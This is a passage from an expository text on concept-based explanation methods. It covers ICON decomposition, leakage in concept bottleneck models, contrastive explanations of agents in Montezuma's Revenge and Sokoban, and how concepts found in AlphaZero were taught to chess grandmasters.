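Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) tested that problem in *ICON decomposition*. They trained a skin-cancer network on pictures without one artefact, the outline of a microscope lens. Then they added the artefact to the pictures used for the audit and made it increasingly common among the melanomas. The network could not have learned to rely on the artefact, so the artefact's importance should have been zero. But two scores that use concept vectors stayed high and drifted erratically as the artefact became more common.

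Rane and colleagues' own method, ICON, divides the variation in a layer's activations among the concepts, the diagnosis and an unexplained remainder. Where concepts overlap, it assigns the shared variation to whichever contributes most. ICON gave the unlearned artefact less than 1% of the total importance in the last two layers. When they trained other networks with the artefact in up to 90% of melanomas, its share at the output rose to 43%.

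ICON is still a linear method that needs the user to supply the concepts. A large remainder may mean that the list lacks an important concept or that the network encodes a listed concept non-linearly. In either case, a doctor who had tested only the textbook signs would know to investigate further.

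## Building a network that must decide through named concepts

Radiologists grade knee osteoarthritis by looking for findings such as bone spurs and a narrowed space between the bones. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) describes a network that must do the same. It estimates ten such findings from an X-ray, then works out the grade from those estimates alone. TCAV, by contrast, looks for doctors' concepts in a network that was trained without them.

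The researchers used 36,369 X-rays from 4,172 patients, with grades from 0 to 3. They measured the typical error in the grade with the root mean square, which gives large errors extra weight. An ordinary network had an error of 0.441. The concept bottleneck had an error of 0.418 with two training methods and 0.435 with a third, so forcing the decision through ten findings did not reduce accuracy. It did reduce accuracy on a second task, naming 200 species of bird from 112 attributes such as wing colour. The ordinary network got 17.5% of the pictures wrong, and the bottleneck versions got between 19.9% and 24.3% wrong.

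A doctor can also correct a bottleneck network. If it wrongly labels a flaw in the image as a bone spur, she can change that value and the network recomputes the grade. Koh and colleagues simulated this by replacing the network's estimates with radiologists' recorded findings. Replacing two of the ten estimates cut the error from over 0.4 to about 0.3. No doctor took part, and the researchers say that only human studies could show whether a radiologist and the network would do better together than either alone.

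The way the findings were recorded may inflate these results. Radiologists assessed most of the findings only in patients whose arthritis had reached a certain grade in at least one knee. The researchers entered zero for everyone else, so the recorded findings contain some information about the grade.

### From X-ray to findings to grade

To build a concept bottleneck, a designer takes an ordinary network and resizes one layer so that it has one unit per concept. The part before that layer, g, turns the X-ray x into concept values. The part after it, f, turns those values into the answer:

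$$\hat{c} = g(x), \qquad \hat{y} = f(\hat{c}).$$

Here g does the job of the map h in the earlier definition of an interpretable representation, except that the network learns it and has to use the result. Training requires examples labelled with both the concepts c and the answer y. Koh and colleagues compared three methods:

- Independent training fits g to the recorded findings and, separately, fits f to predict the grade from the recorded findings.
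- Sequential training fits g in the same way, then fits f to g's estimates.
- Joint training fits both parts at once by minimising the error in the grade plus λ times the error in the findings.

The number λ sets how much weight the findings get in training. At zero, the result is an ordinary network with names attached to ten of its units. In the main knee experiment, λ was 1. With λ lowered to 0.01, replacing the network's estimates with the true findings made its grades slightly less accurate. Independent training gave the least accurate grades before any correction and the most accurate after all ten findings were corrected, because f had learned from true findings.

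An explanation from such a network seems faithful by construction, because the X-ray affects the grade only through the ten concept values. If changing "bone spur" to zero lowers the grade, that effect comes from the network's own computation, whereas LIME relies on a surrogate that may misdescribe the classifier. This appeals to people who think important decisions should use only interpretable models.

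Training on the concepts also makes the network represent them better. When Koh and colleagues used linear models, much as TCAV does, to read the concepts from the ordinary network, the error was 0.68, compared with about 0.53 for the bottleneck. But the bottleneck guarantees only that the network decides through the ten numbers, not that the number called "bone spur" contains information about bone spurs and nothing else.

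### How extra information gets through

Concept leakage is information about the answer that passes through a concept's numerical value without being part of the concept's meaning. Suppose a network has a single concept, "spur present", and counts any value above 0.5 as a yes. Two knees both have spurs, but only one has a narrowed joint space. (The numbers are invented.)

| | Knee A | Knee B |
|---|---|---|
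| Bone spur | present | present |
| Joint space | normal | narrow |
| True grade | 1 | 3 |
| Value of "spur present" | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Grade if f uses the exact value | 1 | 3 |
| Best single grade if f sees only "yes" | 2 | 2 |

The last part of the network gives grade 1 for values between 0.5 and 0.75 and grade 3 for anything higher. It therefore grades both knees correctly, and the concept counts as correct in both. A doctor who reads "grade 3, because a spur is present" can't tell that the joint space made the difference. If she looks at knee A, confirms the spur and sets the value to 1, the grade rises from 1 to 3, which is wrong even though the information she entered is true.

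Joint training rewards this arrangement. With squared errors and λ = 1, a network that gives both spurs a value of 1 has no concept error, but its best grade of 2 is off by one for each knee, for a total of 2. The leaky network has no error in the grades and a small one in the concept:

$$(1-0.6)^2 + (1-0.9)^2 = 0.17.$$

Raising λ above about 12 would make the penalty for this particular leak outweigh its benefit. But values of 0.98 and 1 could carry the same information with a concept error of only 0.0004.

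In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) found leakage using the same knee data. They trained bottleneck networks with one of the ten findings at a time and compared them with a predictor given the radiologists' true value for that finding.

| Source of the grade | Error with one finding (range across the ten) | Error with all ten |
|---|---|---|
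| Joint training | 0.44–0.50 | 0.42 |
| Sequential training | 0.56–0.76 | 0.42 |
| Independent training | 0.58–0.79 | 0.44 |
| True values of the findings | 0.59–0.80 | 0.16 |

With joint training, a network restricted to one finding graded knees almost as well as one with all ten, and far better than the true value of that finding would allow. The true values of all ten findings give an error of only 0.16, so the ten-finding network's accuracy could come from the findings themselves, but accuracy alone can't show whether it does.

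Margeloiu and colleagues suggested that independent training might be the only method that works as intended. Sequential training can leak too, although it looks nearly as safe in their table because g never sees the grade. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) showed this in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*. They removed every 4 and 5 from a set of pictures of handwritten digits and trained a network to estimate two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", which were both false for every remaining picture. A second network then had to tell odd digits from even ones using only the two estimates. It was right 69% of the time, when it should have been right only 50%.

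This happens because the probability the first network gives a concept depends on how far a picture lies from the boundary between yes and no. A 9 may get a higher value for "is a 4" than a 0 because it looks more like a 4. The second network can use such differences even though nobody trained the first to supply them.

### Attempts to stop the leak

An obvious repair is to round each value to yes or no before it reaches f. In the example this removes the leak, at the price of giving both knees grade 2. Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2022), compared such "hard" concepts with the usual "soft" ones on the bird pictures:

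| Bird network | Correct species | All 112 attributes correct |
|---|---|---|
| Soft, joint training, λ = 0.01 | 82.1% | 0.1% |
| Soft, independent training | 72.8% | 48.1% |
| Hard | 79.5% | 68.0% |
| Hard, attributes predicted in sequence | 81.7% | 81.4% |

The soft joint network named the species well but almost never got the full list of attributes right. Correcting attributes helped the hard networks but made the sequential and joint soft ones worse. In the last version, the network predicts the attributes one at a time, using the earlier ones to predict the later ones, so it can learn that some combinations, such as fur and scales, don't occur together. This makes training slower. On a second data set of hospital records, each pass through the training data took 173 seconds, compared with 27 for the simpler hard network.

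Rounding concepts to yes or no can still let unintended information through. Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of random, meaningless yes-or-no concepts captured a surprising amount of information about the digits. They also tested a method that makes the concept representations uncorrelated, but could still predict each concept from the parts of the network meant for the others, because uncorrelated quantities can still depend on each other.

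More recent methods find other ways to restrict how information passes through the concepts. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) limits which concepts may influence which answers. *Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026) replaces the numerical values with a written caption and trains a separate text classifier to predict the label from it. This prevents the model from encoding extra information in decimal places, though its choice of words could still convey more than the words mean.

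A low leakage score can be misleading. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) measured leakage as how much more each predicted concept reveals about the answer than the concept's true value does. A standard bottleneck scored 0.0523, and a design called ECBM scored 0.0017. But ECBM predicts the answer from the image instead of from its concepts, so its low score doesn't show that the concepts explain the answer.

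### When a unit deserves a concept's name

Marconato and colleagues give conditions for transferring a human concept's name to a value inside a machine. They imagine a person with a set of knobs, each controlling one property of a scene, and a display of the machine's values. The person turns the knobs, watches which values move, and names the values accordingly. This works if two conditions hold:

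- While a concept's own knob stays still, its value stays the same however the person turns the others. This is the check for colour and shape described earlier.
- As the person turns the concept's own knob in one direction, its value moves consistently in one direction, at least on average.

The value called "spur present" fails the first condition because it rises from 0.6 to 0.9 when the joint space goes from normal to narrow, even if the spur stays the same. It meets the second condition if knees without spurs get lower values, say 0.1. The name is still not justified, because the value also responds to joint space.

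A value can also mislead even if it contains information only about its concept. Suppose the value for a spur is 0.1 when there is none, 0.9 when it is small and 0.4 when it is large, whatever the rest of the knee looks like. A doctor would read the 0.4 as doubt about whether there is a spur, even though the spur is large.

Marconato and colleagues prove that values meeting these conditions cannot leak. They measure leakage by how much a value improves the prediction of something it should not reveal. If half of the knees with spurs have a narrow joint space, knowing that a knee has spurs leaves one bit of uncertainty about its joint space. Seeing whether the value is 0.6 or 0.9 removes that uncertainty, so the leak is one bit, the maximum in this case.

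Havasi and colleagues attribute leaks to the use of continuous values for yes-or-no concepts, but Marconato and colleagues argue that a continuous value does no harm if only the concept itself can change it. Their account fits the evidence better because it also covers leaks through yes-or-no values.

The conditions are hard to check on real patients. Spurs and narrowed joints often occur together because the same disease produces both. Their occurring together doesn't violate the first condition, which concerns what happens when one changes and the other does not. But a tester can't narrow a patient's joint to see whether the spur value changes, and would need edited X-rays or pairs of knees that differ in only one finding.

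### When the list of concepts is too short

Knees A and B were a problem because joint space was missing from the list. Mahinpei and colleagues studied this problem with three independent yes-or-no properties and an answer that was "yes" when at least two of them held. They gave a network labels for only two of the properties and measured the chance that it would rank a random "yes" case above a random "no" case. The true values of two properties give a score of 0.875, but joint training reached 0.999 because the two units also encoded information about the third property.

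Adding a spare unlabeled unit did not solve this. The unit did not reliably learn the missing property and sometimes learned about the two properties that already had units.

A side channel applies the same idea more deliberately by letting f use extra information z from the input alongside the named concepts. Koh and colleagues had warned that this could stop corrections from working. If a doctor deletes a spur from the list while z still encodes it, the grade may not change.

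Havasi and colleagues combined hard concepts with a side channel of 20 unlabelled yes-or-no units for the hospital records and 100 for the birds. When they withheld some of the concepts during training, the side channel made up the lost accuracy. On the hospital records, corrections worked as well as they did in a network trained with every concept. On the birds, they were weaker only when the network was trained with very few groups of attributes.

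Users can also turn the side channel off, in which case the network averages over the values z would usually take given the named concepts. Comparing the two modes gives a completeness score like that of Yeh and colleagues, but based on information instead of accuracy:

$$C = \frac{\text{information about the answer in the concepts}}{\text{information about the answer in the concepts and the input together}}.$$

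A side channel makes an explanation less complete, but the explanation can still be sound. A low C indicates that much of the decision depends on something other than the named concepts.

Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, argues that trying to eliminate leakage is a mistake and that some leakage is "benign". Real lists of concepts are nearly always too short. A network without the concept "scales" will struggle to recognise reptiles unless it gets that information some other way. The paper also counts side channels as a route for leakage. It proposes training the network so that its answers stay accurate when someone replaces all its predicted concepts with the true values.

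This would prevent the wrong jump in knee A's grade, but the doctor would still read that the grade was based on a spur when it was based on the joint space. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that no network, leaky or not, can fully explain its predictions with a short list of concepts. That is true, but a side channel with a completeness score at least shows the gap. Benign leakage may be enough for a doctor who wants good grades that respond to corrections, but not for an auditor who wants to know what the network relied on.

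### Concepts labelled by other models

Expert labels are expensive, so many researchers now get labels from vision-language models, which relate pictures to text. CLIP, for example, can score how well the phrase "black wings" fits a photograph. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2025) compares these labels with human ones. The table shows the results for a standard bottleneck with human labels and a "label-free" one that uses CLIP. All scores have a maximum of 1, and lower leakage is better.

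| Pictures | Labels | Answers | Concepts | Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer-drawn shapes | Human | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.18 |
| | CLIP | 0.96 | 0.31 | 0.64 |
| Celebrity faces | Human | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.41 |
| | CLIP | 0.99 | 0.41 | 0.53 |
| Birds | Human | 0.69 | 0.91 | 0.10 |
| | CLIP | 0.68 | 0.25 | 0.01 |

The answers were about as good with CLIP's labels as with human labels, but the concepts were much worse. Leakage may explain this for the shapes, but not for the birds. There, the version trained on CLIP's labels leaked less by this measure than the one trained on human labels, so a concept can evidently have the wrong meaning without scoring as leaky.

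Label quality also varied with the pictures. Grounding DINO, a model that finds described objects in images, had a precision of 97% on the birds and 18% on the shapes. Debole and colleagues suspect that the artificial scenes were too different from its training data. They did not test larger models, which may label better.

*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) directly tests the label-free design by shuffling CLIP's scores. A network that relied on the concepts' meanings should then do no better than chance. The label-free network leaked strongly, because its last layer could predict the class from the exact concept values.

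Researchers have also put concept layers into language models. *Gated Concept Adapters* (2026) describes Text Bottleneck Models, which classify a text through concepts written in ordinary language, often proposed by another language model. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, reports that such layers often reduce accuracy because they discard information the named concepts don't cover. It describes a design that adds an unlabelled pathway and uses adversarial training to remove information about the named concepts from that pathway. This addresses Koh and colleagues' worry that a side channel might retain information about a spur the doctor had deleted.

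The largest of these efforts is Steerling, a language model with more than a hundred thousand concepts, described in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026). Its developers aim for millions. A longer list leaves less out, but it also makes accuracy weaker evidence that the concepts are right. Mahinpei and colleagues found that leakage grew as they added random concepts, and Debole and colleagues suspect that large vocabularies preserve information about the answer even when the concepts mean nothing. A model could therefore perform well with a hundred thousand named units and still have many of the names wrong. Checking the names would mean testing the units one by one, as with the spur value.

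## Explaining a game-playing agent in the player's own terms

The designers of a concept bottleneck choose its concepts. For programs that plan a series of actions, one research group has instead tried having the user supply the concepts, which the system must then use to explain its decisions.

Their main example is Montezuma's Revenge, a 1984 video game in which a character crosses rooms full of traps and enemies to collect treasure. On the first screen, the character has to climb down to the lowest platform, jump over a skull, climb a ladder and pick up a key. Suppose a program has planned this route, and someone watching asks why the character doesn't walk left instead of jumping. The program can simulate walking left and find that it fails. But it represents each moment of the game as an image or as the contents of the game machine's memory, and neither has labels like "skull" that the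 program could use to explain the failure.

Sreedharan, Soni and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Gap*, call this a vocabulary mismatch and say the AI system should have to bridge it, however it reasons internally. Kambhampati, Sreedharan and colleagues (2021), in *Symbols as a Lingua Franca for Bridging Human-AI Chasm*, argue that the alternatives would put too much of the work on people, who would have to either learn the machine's internal representations or exchange raw images and video with it. For example, someone watching a replay of the failed walk sees that the move went wrong but still has to guess which feature of the scene was responsible.

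LIME and TCAV explain single classifications, but Sreedharan and colleagues wanted to answer questions of the form "why this plan and not that one?" The alternative the user expected is called the foil, and an explanation that compares it with the plan is called contrastive.

### Finding the missing condition

The user first lists concepts that might matter in the game, such as "on a ladder", "holding the key" or "skull on left". For each one, the system trains a classifier on example states with and without it, so that it can describe any game state by which concepts are true and which are false. The user then proposes a foil, and the system runs it in its own model of the game. If the foil does at least as well as the plan, the system can switch to it. Otherwise, the foil either fails at some action or reaches the goal at a higher cost.

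When an action fails, the system looks for a missing precondition, meaning something that must be true for the action to work. The candidates are all the concepts that are false in the failing state. The system takes random walks from states along the plan and the foil, and collects other states where the same action works. If a candidate is false in one of these, the action can't require it. In symbols, if H is the set of remaining candidates and C(s) is the set of concepts that are true in a working state s, each new state reduces H to

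$$H \cap C(s).$$

Take four concepts that are all false when the character stands on the lowest platform with the skull to its left: "holding the key", "on the top platform", "beside a ladder" and "no skull on left". (The list and the sampled states are invented.) Three states are enough to find the answer:

| State where moving left works | Candidate it eliminates | Candidates left |
|---|---|---|
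| Top platform, beside a ladder, no key | holding the key | on the top platform, beside a ladder, no skull on left |
| Lowest platform, beside a ladder, no key, skull far away | on the top platform | beside a ladder, no skull on left |
| Lowest platform, away from the ladders, no key, skull on the right | beside a ladder | no skull on left |

The system then tells the user that moving left failed because the move requires "no skull on left", which was false. It names only one missing precondition even if there are several, so the explanation can be sound but incomplete. It does this because research on explanation suggests that people prefer selective answers.

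A foil that works but costs more needs a different search. Sreedharan and colleagues added an attack action to their example, so that a user could ask why the character doesn't attack the skull. For an action a and a set of concepts K, the system estimates the lowest cost of the action in any state where those concepts are true:

$$\text{cost}(K, a) = \min\{\text{cost of } a \text{ in } s : K \subseteq C(s)\}.$$

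Here the system can report that attacking with the skull on the left costs at least 500, while the whole plan costs 20. It tries single concepts before combinations and stops once the minimum costs of the foil's actions add up to more than the plan's cost. It estimates these minimums from the states it sampled, so an attack might cost less in a state it never visited.

Both kinds of answer describe the game as the system models it. They show why the foil is worse, but not how the program chose its plan. Sreedharan and colleagues acknowledge that an agent may not act in line with its own model, in which case these explanations could lead people to trust it too much.

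### When the list has no word for the problem

If the user had left "no skull on left" off the list, the third state would have eliminated the last candidate. When no candidates remain, no single concept the user supplied separates the failing state from the states where the action works. The system then reports that its vocabulary is too limited to explain the failure.

Few explanation methods do this, and LIME and TCAV give no such warning on their own. A low completeness score can reveal a gap, and Yeh and colleagues suggest that users then label more concepts. But that score is an average over many inputs, whereas the empty list concerns the one failure the user asked about.

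The book *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024), which has a chapter on the method, describes how the system could then ask the user for the missing concept. The system would show the failing state beside a similar one where the action works, and ask what is true only in the working state. If the user answers "there's no skull in the way", the system would show more working states to check that this holds in all of them. If it doesn't, the user would have to suggest something else.

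The system can also report a missing concept when none is missing. In Sreedharan and colleagues' experiments, some classifiers failed to detect a concept that was present, so the search eliminated the correct precondition and left the list empty. The list can also end up empty when the user has the right words but the rule combines them. For example, a door might open for a character who has a key or a hammer. The search will eliminate both "has key" and "has hammer", because the door sometimes opens for a character without a key and sometimes for one without a hammer. The system can solve this by adding "has key or hammer" as a candidate, which requires nothing new from the user.

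The search may also keep an irrelevant concept if it is nearly always true, such as "not on a rope", and happens to be false at the moment of failure. The user would then get a wrong explanation in familiar words.

### Why a correct explanation scored 0.51

Sreedharan and colleagues note that explanations could easily confirm what the user already believes, because the concepts come from the user. To guard against this, they use a confidence score that estimates the probability that a concept really is a precondition. Each state where the action works and the concept is true raises the score, but much less for a common concept than for a rare one.

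Suppose a concept is true in a share p of all states, and π is the probability we gave it of being a precondition before sampling. If it is true in all n working states, and the classifiers make no mistakes, the score is

$$\frac{\pi}{\pi + (1-\pi)\,p^{\,n}}.$$

The term pⁿ is the chance that an irrelevant concept would be true in all n states by luck. With π at 0.5, the probability that a concept is relevant reaches 0.999 after ten working states if the concept is true half the time. If it is true 99.95% of the time, the probability is only 0.51 after a hundred working states, because an irrelevant concept that common would have a 95% chance of being true in all of them.

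Something similar happened with one of the three foils on the first Montezuma screen. The system found the right precondition but gave it a score of only 0.511, because the concept was so common that its presence in the working states was weak evidence. (The paper's appendix gives an average of 0.504 for the three foils, which can't be right if 0.511 was the lowest, but either figure is close to a coin toss.)

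About 100 samples had ruled out all the other candidates. The formula doesn't account for that because it considers each concept separately. If the list were certain to contain the answer, the last remaining candidate would have to be right. Without that certainty, a score of 0.51 is a reasonable warning. But a system that showed only explanations scoring above, say, 0.6 would have withheld a correct one. Sreedharan and colleagues leave the threshold to whoever runs the system and suggest basing it on the harm a wrong explanation would do.

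The score also reduces false alarms. When a classifier fails to find a concept in a working state, the system lowers that concept's probability and drops the concept only when the probability falls below 0.01.

### Testing the explanations on people

Sreedharan and colleagues chose the Montezuma concepts themselves, ten for each of two screens. To collect concepts from other people, they used Sokoban, a puzzle where the player pushes a box to a target. They made one version where pushing carries a larger penalty until the player turns on a switch, and another where pushing from certain pink cells carries a larger penalty. Graduate students unfamiliar with the research played these games and described the concepts they thought relevant to particular actions. Six students gave 25 different concepts for the switch version, and seven gave 38 for the other.

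The researchers edited this vocabulary before the system used it. They merged similar descriptions, left out strategies and a few concepts they couldn't understand, and wrote a script to find examples of each remaining concept. This left 18 concepts for one game and 32 for the other. The classifiers were more than 99% accurate on average, but that figure measures agreement with the scripts, and the paper reports no check that the scripts matched what the students had meant.

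The search found the right precondition or cost rule in every test, and its confidence in the Sokoban explanations averaged more than 0.99. But every list contained the right concept, so the tests did not measure how reliably the system detects a missing concept.

Twenty students then compared two explanations of a failed foil in Montezuma. One named the missing precondition, while the other only showed which action had failed and where. Nineteen found the precondition more useful. Another 20 students compared two explanations of a costly foil in Sokoban. One used concepts, while the other listed the exact cost of each step. Sixteen preferred the one with concepts. On a scale from 1 to 5, students rated the completeness of the explanations they chose at about 3.5 for preconditions and 3.2 for costs.

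The result for costs is uncertain because the paper's appendix gives 14 of 20 instead of 16. The paper reports p-values of 0.00000001 for preconditions and 0.03 for costs, but an exact two-sided binomial test gives about 0.00004 for preconditions (19 of 20) and, for costs, 0.01 with 16 of 20 or 0.12 with 14, so the preference for cost explanations could be chance. The preference for precondition explanations is clear, but the alternative gave no reason for the failure.

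A further experiment measured how well people played. In this version of Sokoban, players can't push the box until the switch is on. Whenever players tried an impossible action, the game restarted and showed them an explanation. One group read which precondition was missing, while the other saw a saliency map, a heatmap of the parts of the screen an AI agent would focus on, which always included the switch. The researchers collected 60 responses and discarded 12 from people who did not report looking at the explanation.

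| Explanation | Students | Average time to finish | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing precondition | 23 | 43.8 seconds | 35.9 |
| Heatmap | 25 | 134.2 seconds | 52.6 |

The p-values were 0.021 for time and 0.038 for steps. The heatmap group's average time is imprecise, with a 95% interval of plus or minus 62 seconds. The interval could not be that wide if all 25 students had finished within the intended three-minute limit, so some must have run well over it. A few slow players may account for much of the gap.

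The experiment suggests that people learn a rule faster by reading it than by seeing where it applies. Highlighting the switch, like the heatmap of the red sports car, did not show players which properties mattered. But the rule is part of the game, so learning it is not the same as understanding an agent. The students also never asked their own questions, because the researchers had made up all the foils by playing the games.

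Graduate students have practice stating and applying abstract rules, and these games contain only a few objects, most with everyday names. The studies can't show whether a patient or a warehouse worker could list the concepts that matter in a messier setting.

### Better concepts and missing ones

In *State2Explanation*, Das, Chernova and Kim (2023) argue that facts like "skull on left" are too low-level. In chess, a knight's position means little by itself, whereas "king safety" connects a move to the aim of the game. They tested such concepts on 75 crowd workers who played Connect 4 before and after watching an expert program. Workers improved more when the program explained its moves through these concepts than when it gave only the moves or their numerical values.

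The same approach was not enough for 105 workers who played Lunar Lander, in which players land a spacecraft by firing its engines in quick succession. The explanations could give four reasons for each firing, such as reducing tilt and saving fuel. Scores improved significantly only when Das and colleagues both removed the less urgent reasons and grouped repeated actions into a single statement. In both games, players got a more useful level of description, but experts chose the concepts without their input.

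Users may also want to teach a system a concept so they can give it instructions. In *Towards customizable reinforcement learning agents*, Soni, Thakur and colleagues (2022) used a Minecraft-like game in which the user wants the agent to keep out of a storage area, but the system has no concept of that area. The system does have the information that the agent can pick up a broken ladder only there, so it looks for likely examples of the concept in the states just before the agent picks up a ladder. It then asks the user yes-or-no questions about these and nearby states.

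The system needed 303 to 382 answers to learn this one concept, after which the agent always avoided the area and still completed its task. The answers came from a simulated user who was always right, and few real people would answer 300 questions to define "storage area". Soni and colleagues point out that later users could reuse the concept without having to teach it again.

Ordinary language can be quicker. In *InterPreT* (2024), a person explains why a robot can't carry out an action, and the system turns the explanation into a new precondition. For example, if the robot can't pick up a coaster, the system can learn that an object must be graspable to be picked up. Users can also adopt the machine's terms. *InterPReT* (2026), a separate project with a similar name, describes a driving program that summarised its strategy for people without coding experience. The summary used a variable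 called "border" to indicate a sharp corner ahead, and one user then told the program to accelerate when "border<0.4".

Designers can also look for gaps in a vocabulary before anyone asks a question. Raman, Milani and Fang (2026), in *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning*, count a concept as relevant if leaving it out would merge situations that call for different actions. Without a concept for the skull, a clear platform and one with a skull to the left could have the same description. If moving left is worth 10 points in one case and −100 in the other, the "abstraction error" is at least 110. (The numbers are invented.)

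Raman and colleagues' algorithm is for agents that base their decisions on named concepts. It looks for a small set of concepts that keeps this error low. When the agents could detect concepts perfectly, the algorithm beat three simpler ways of choosing concepts in four of five test environments. Raman and colleagues did not test whether people understood the resulting agents, and the algorithm can choose only from concepts that someone has already supplied.

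Sreedharan and colleagues' method also assumes that the user and the system divide behaviour into the same actions, such as "move left". This assumption is harder to meet for a vehicle that can steer at any angle. *Large Language Model Explainability for Planning Lunar Rover Trajectories under Uncertainty* (2026) makes a similar point about newer systems that use language models to answer "why not?" questions. These systems depend on separate, labelled actions and states, and do not carry over to planners that deal with continuous motion.

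Showing two states side by side can prompt a user to mention a concept they forgot, but may not help if they never had the concept. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* reports no general method for teaching users such concepts. Kambhampati and colleagues expect this problem to arise with AI systems that outperform people, and suggest borrowing strategies from tutoring software.

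## Teaching grandmasters concepts found in AlphaZero

A user can't supply a concept that no person has. AlphaZero, a chess program from DeepMind, may contain such concepts. It learned by playing against itself, without seeing any human games, and became stronger than any human player. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked inside the program for concepts that chess experts lack, then tried to teach them to four of the world's best players. Their preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), describes more of the puzzles they used.

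The project builds on a diagram by Been Kim, one of its authors, that shows human concepts (H) and machine concepts (M) as overlapping circles. Explanations built from well-chosen image patches or medical signs stay in the overlap, M ∩ H. In a 2022 keynote, *Beyond interpretability*, Kim called for a language that would let people learn from AI. That would mean learning concepts in M − H, which only the machine has.

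In chess, the overlap between human and machine knowledge is large. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) could predict many human chess concepts from the trained network's activations. Schut and colleagues also define M − H broadly enough to include new connections between concepts people already have.

### Finding concepts without labels

AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search. For any position, the network outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. The search uses these numbers to explore continuations and choose one line of play. Schut and colleagues represent a concept as a direction in one layer's activations, as TCAV does. But TCAV needs labelled examples, and nobody can label examples of an unknown concept, so Schut and colleagues instead compared the lines the search chose with the lines it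 rejected.

To find advanced ideas, the researchers focused on positions where two versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. The versions were 75 points apart on chess's Elo rating scale. By the standard formula, the stronger one would score about 61% against the weaker.

For each candidate concept, they look for a vector v that solves this problem:

$$\min_v \lVert v \rVert_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad v \cdot z_t^{+} \ge v \cdot z_t^{-} \quad \text{for every } t \le T.$$

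Here z⁺ₜ is the layer's activation t moves into the chosen line, z⁻ₜ is the activation at the same point in a rejected line, and T is the length of the line. Minimising ‖v‖₁, the sum of the absolute values of v's entries, tends to push most of them to zero. The vector v should use few neurons and score the chosen line at least as high as the rejected one at every step.

Taken literally, v = 0 meets every constraint, so a working version needs some minimum gap between the two scores. Suppose the gap must be at least 1 and the layer has two neurons. (The numbers are invented.)

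| | Chosen line | Rejected line | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| After one move | (5, 3) | (3, 2) | (2, 1) |
| After two moves | (6, 1) | (2, 4) | (4, −3) |

The smallest solution is v = (0.5, 0), which gives gaps of 1 and 2. The second neuron gets zero weight because it is more active on the chosen line at one step and on the rejected line at the other.

Schut and colleagues reversed the inequality for plans that avoid something, such as losing a piece. They ignored pairs of lines that the search rated about equally, since the choice between them could be arbitrary. They also added rejected lines that branched off later, so fewer vectors fit by accident.

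They checked the method on concepts that people had already labelled. For themes from the Strategic Test Suite, a collection of chess puzzles, the constraints held on about 92% of unseen examples at layer 19, the last layer before the network splits into its two outputs.

### Keeping what is teachable and new

Many of the vectors represented familiar concepts or applied to only one position. Schut and colleagues therefore tested whether another network could learn each concept. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero, saved during training, that chose the final version's best move in fewer than 20% of the concept's example positions. They trained the student to match the final version's move probabilities on some of these positions and tested it on the rest. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates.

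Students that trained on a concept's positions improved more than those that trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. They also improved more on the random positions, so part of what they learned was probably general chess skill.

The remaining concepts had to be new relative to human play. Schut and colleagues ran 17,184 positions from grandmasters' games and 17,184 from AlphaZero's games through the network. At layer 19, the activations from AlphaZero's games spanned 8,269 independent directions, compared with 7,857 for the human games. The researchers then reconstructed each concept vector twice, once using k directions from the human games and once using k from AlphaZero's. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's directions gave the smaller error for every k they tried. This removed another 27.1%, leaving less than 2% of the original candidates.

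This filter compares games, which are an imperfect record of what players know. It could classify an idea as new when grandmasters understand it but seldom play it.

### Four grandmasters and 13 concepts

The preprint names the participants as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, who have all won world titles. Each worked on three or four concepts, in three phases:

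- In phase 1, they solved about four puzzles per concept.
- In phase 2, they studied the same puzzles alongside AlphaZero's calculated lines.
- In phase 3, they solved new puzzles for the same concepts.

The researchers never described the concepts in words or told the players which puzzles belonged together. Each player saw 36 to 48 puzzles, counting the phase 1 puzzles twice because phase 2 repeated them. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

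| Grandmaster | Phase 1 | Phase 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |

In the preprint, the last score is 44%, which would be 7 of 16. Either way, all four players improved, and together they went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24 out of 51.

The sample is very small, and Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept. Scores rose for 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for 3 and fell for 2. They report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12, and call this statistically significant. But that standard error looks too small. Scores change by whole puzzles, so with this average and this split of rises, ties and falls, the usual formula gives a standard error of at least about 0.3. A sign test, which counts only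 the rises and falls, gives a p-value of 0.11.

The grandmaster study also lacked a comparison group like the one in the network experiment, where some students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. Players who had just seen a dozen of AlphaZero's solutions might have started looking for strange, quiet moves in every puzzle, whatever the concept. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but think it less likely with players who routinely search for unobvious ideas.

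Puzzle difficulty is another problem. The researchers assigned puzzles to phases 1 and 3 at random, which prevents deliberate bias, but four puzzles per phase are too few to even out differences in difficulty. The scoring also adds noise, because in phase 3 the players often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments but chose another, which counted as wrong.

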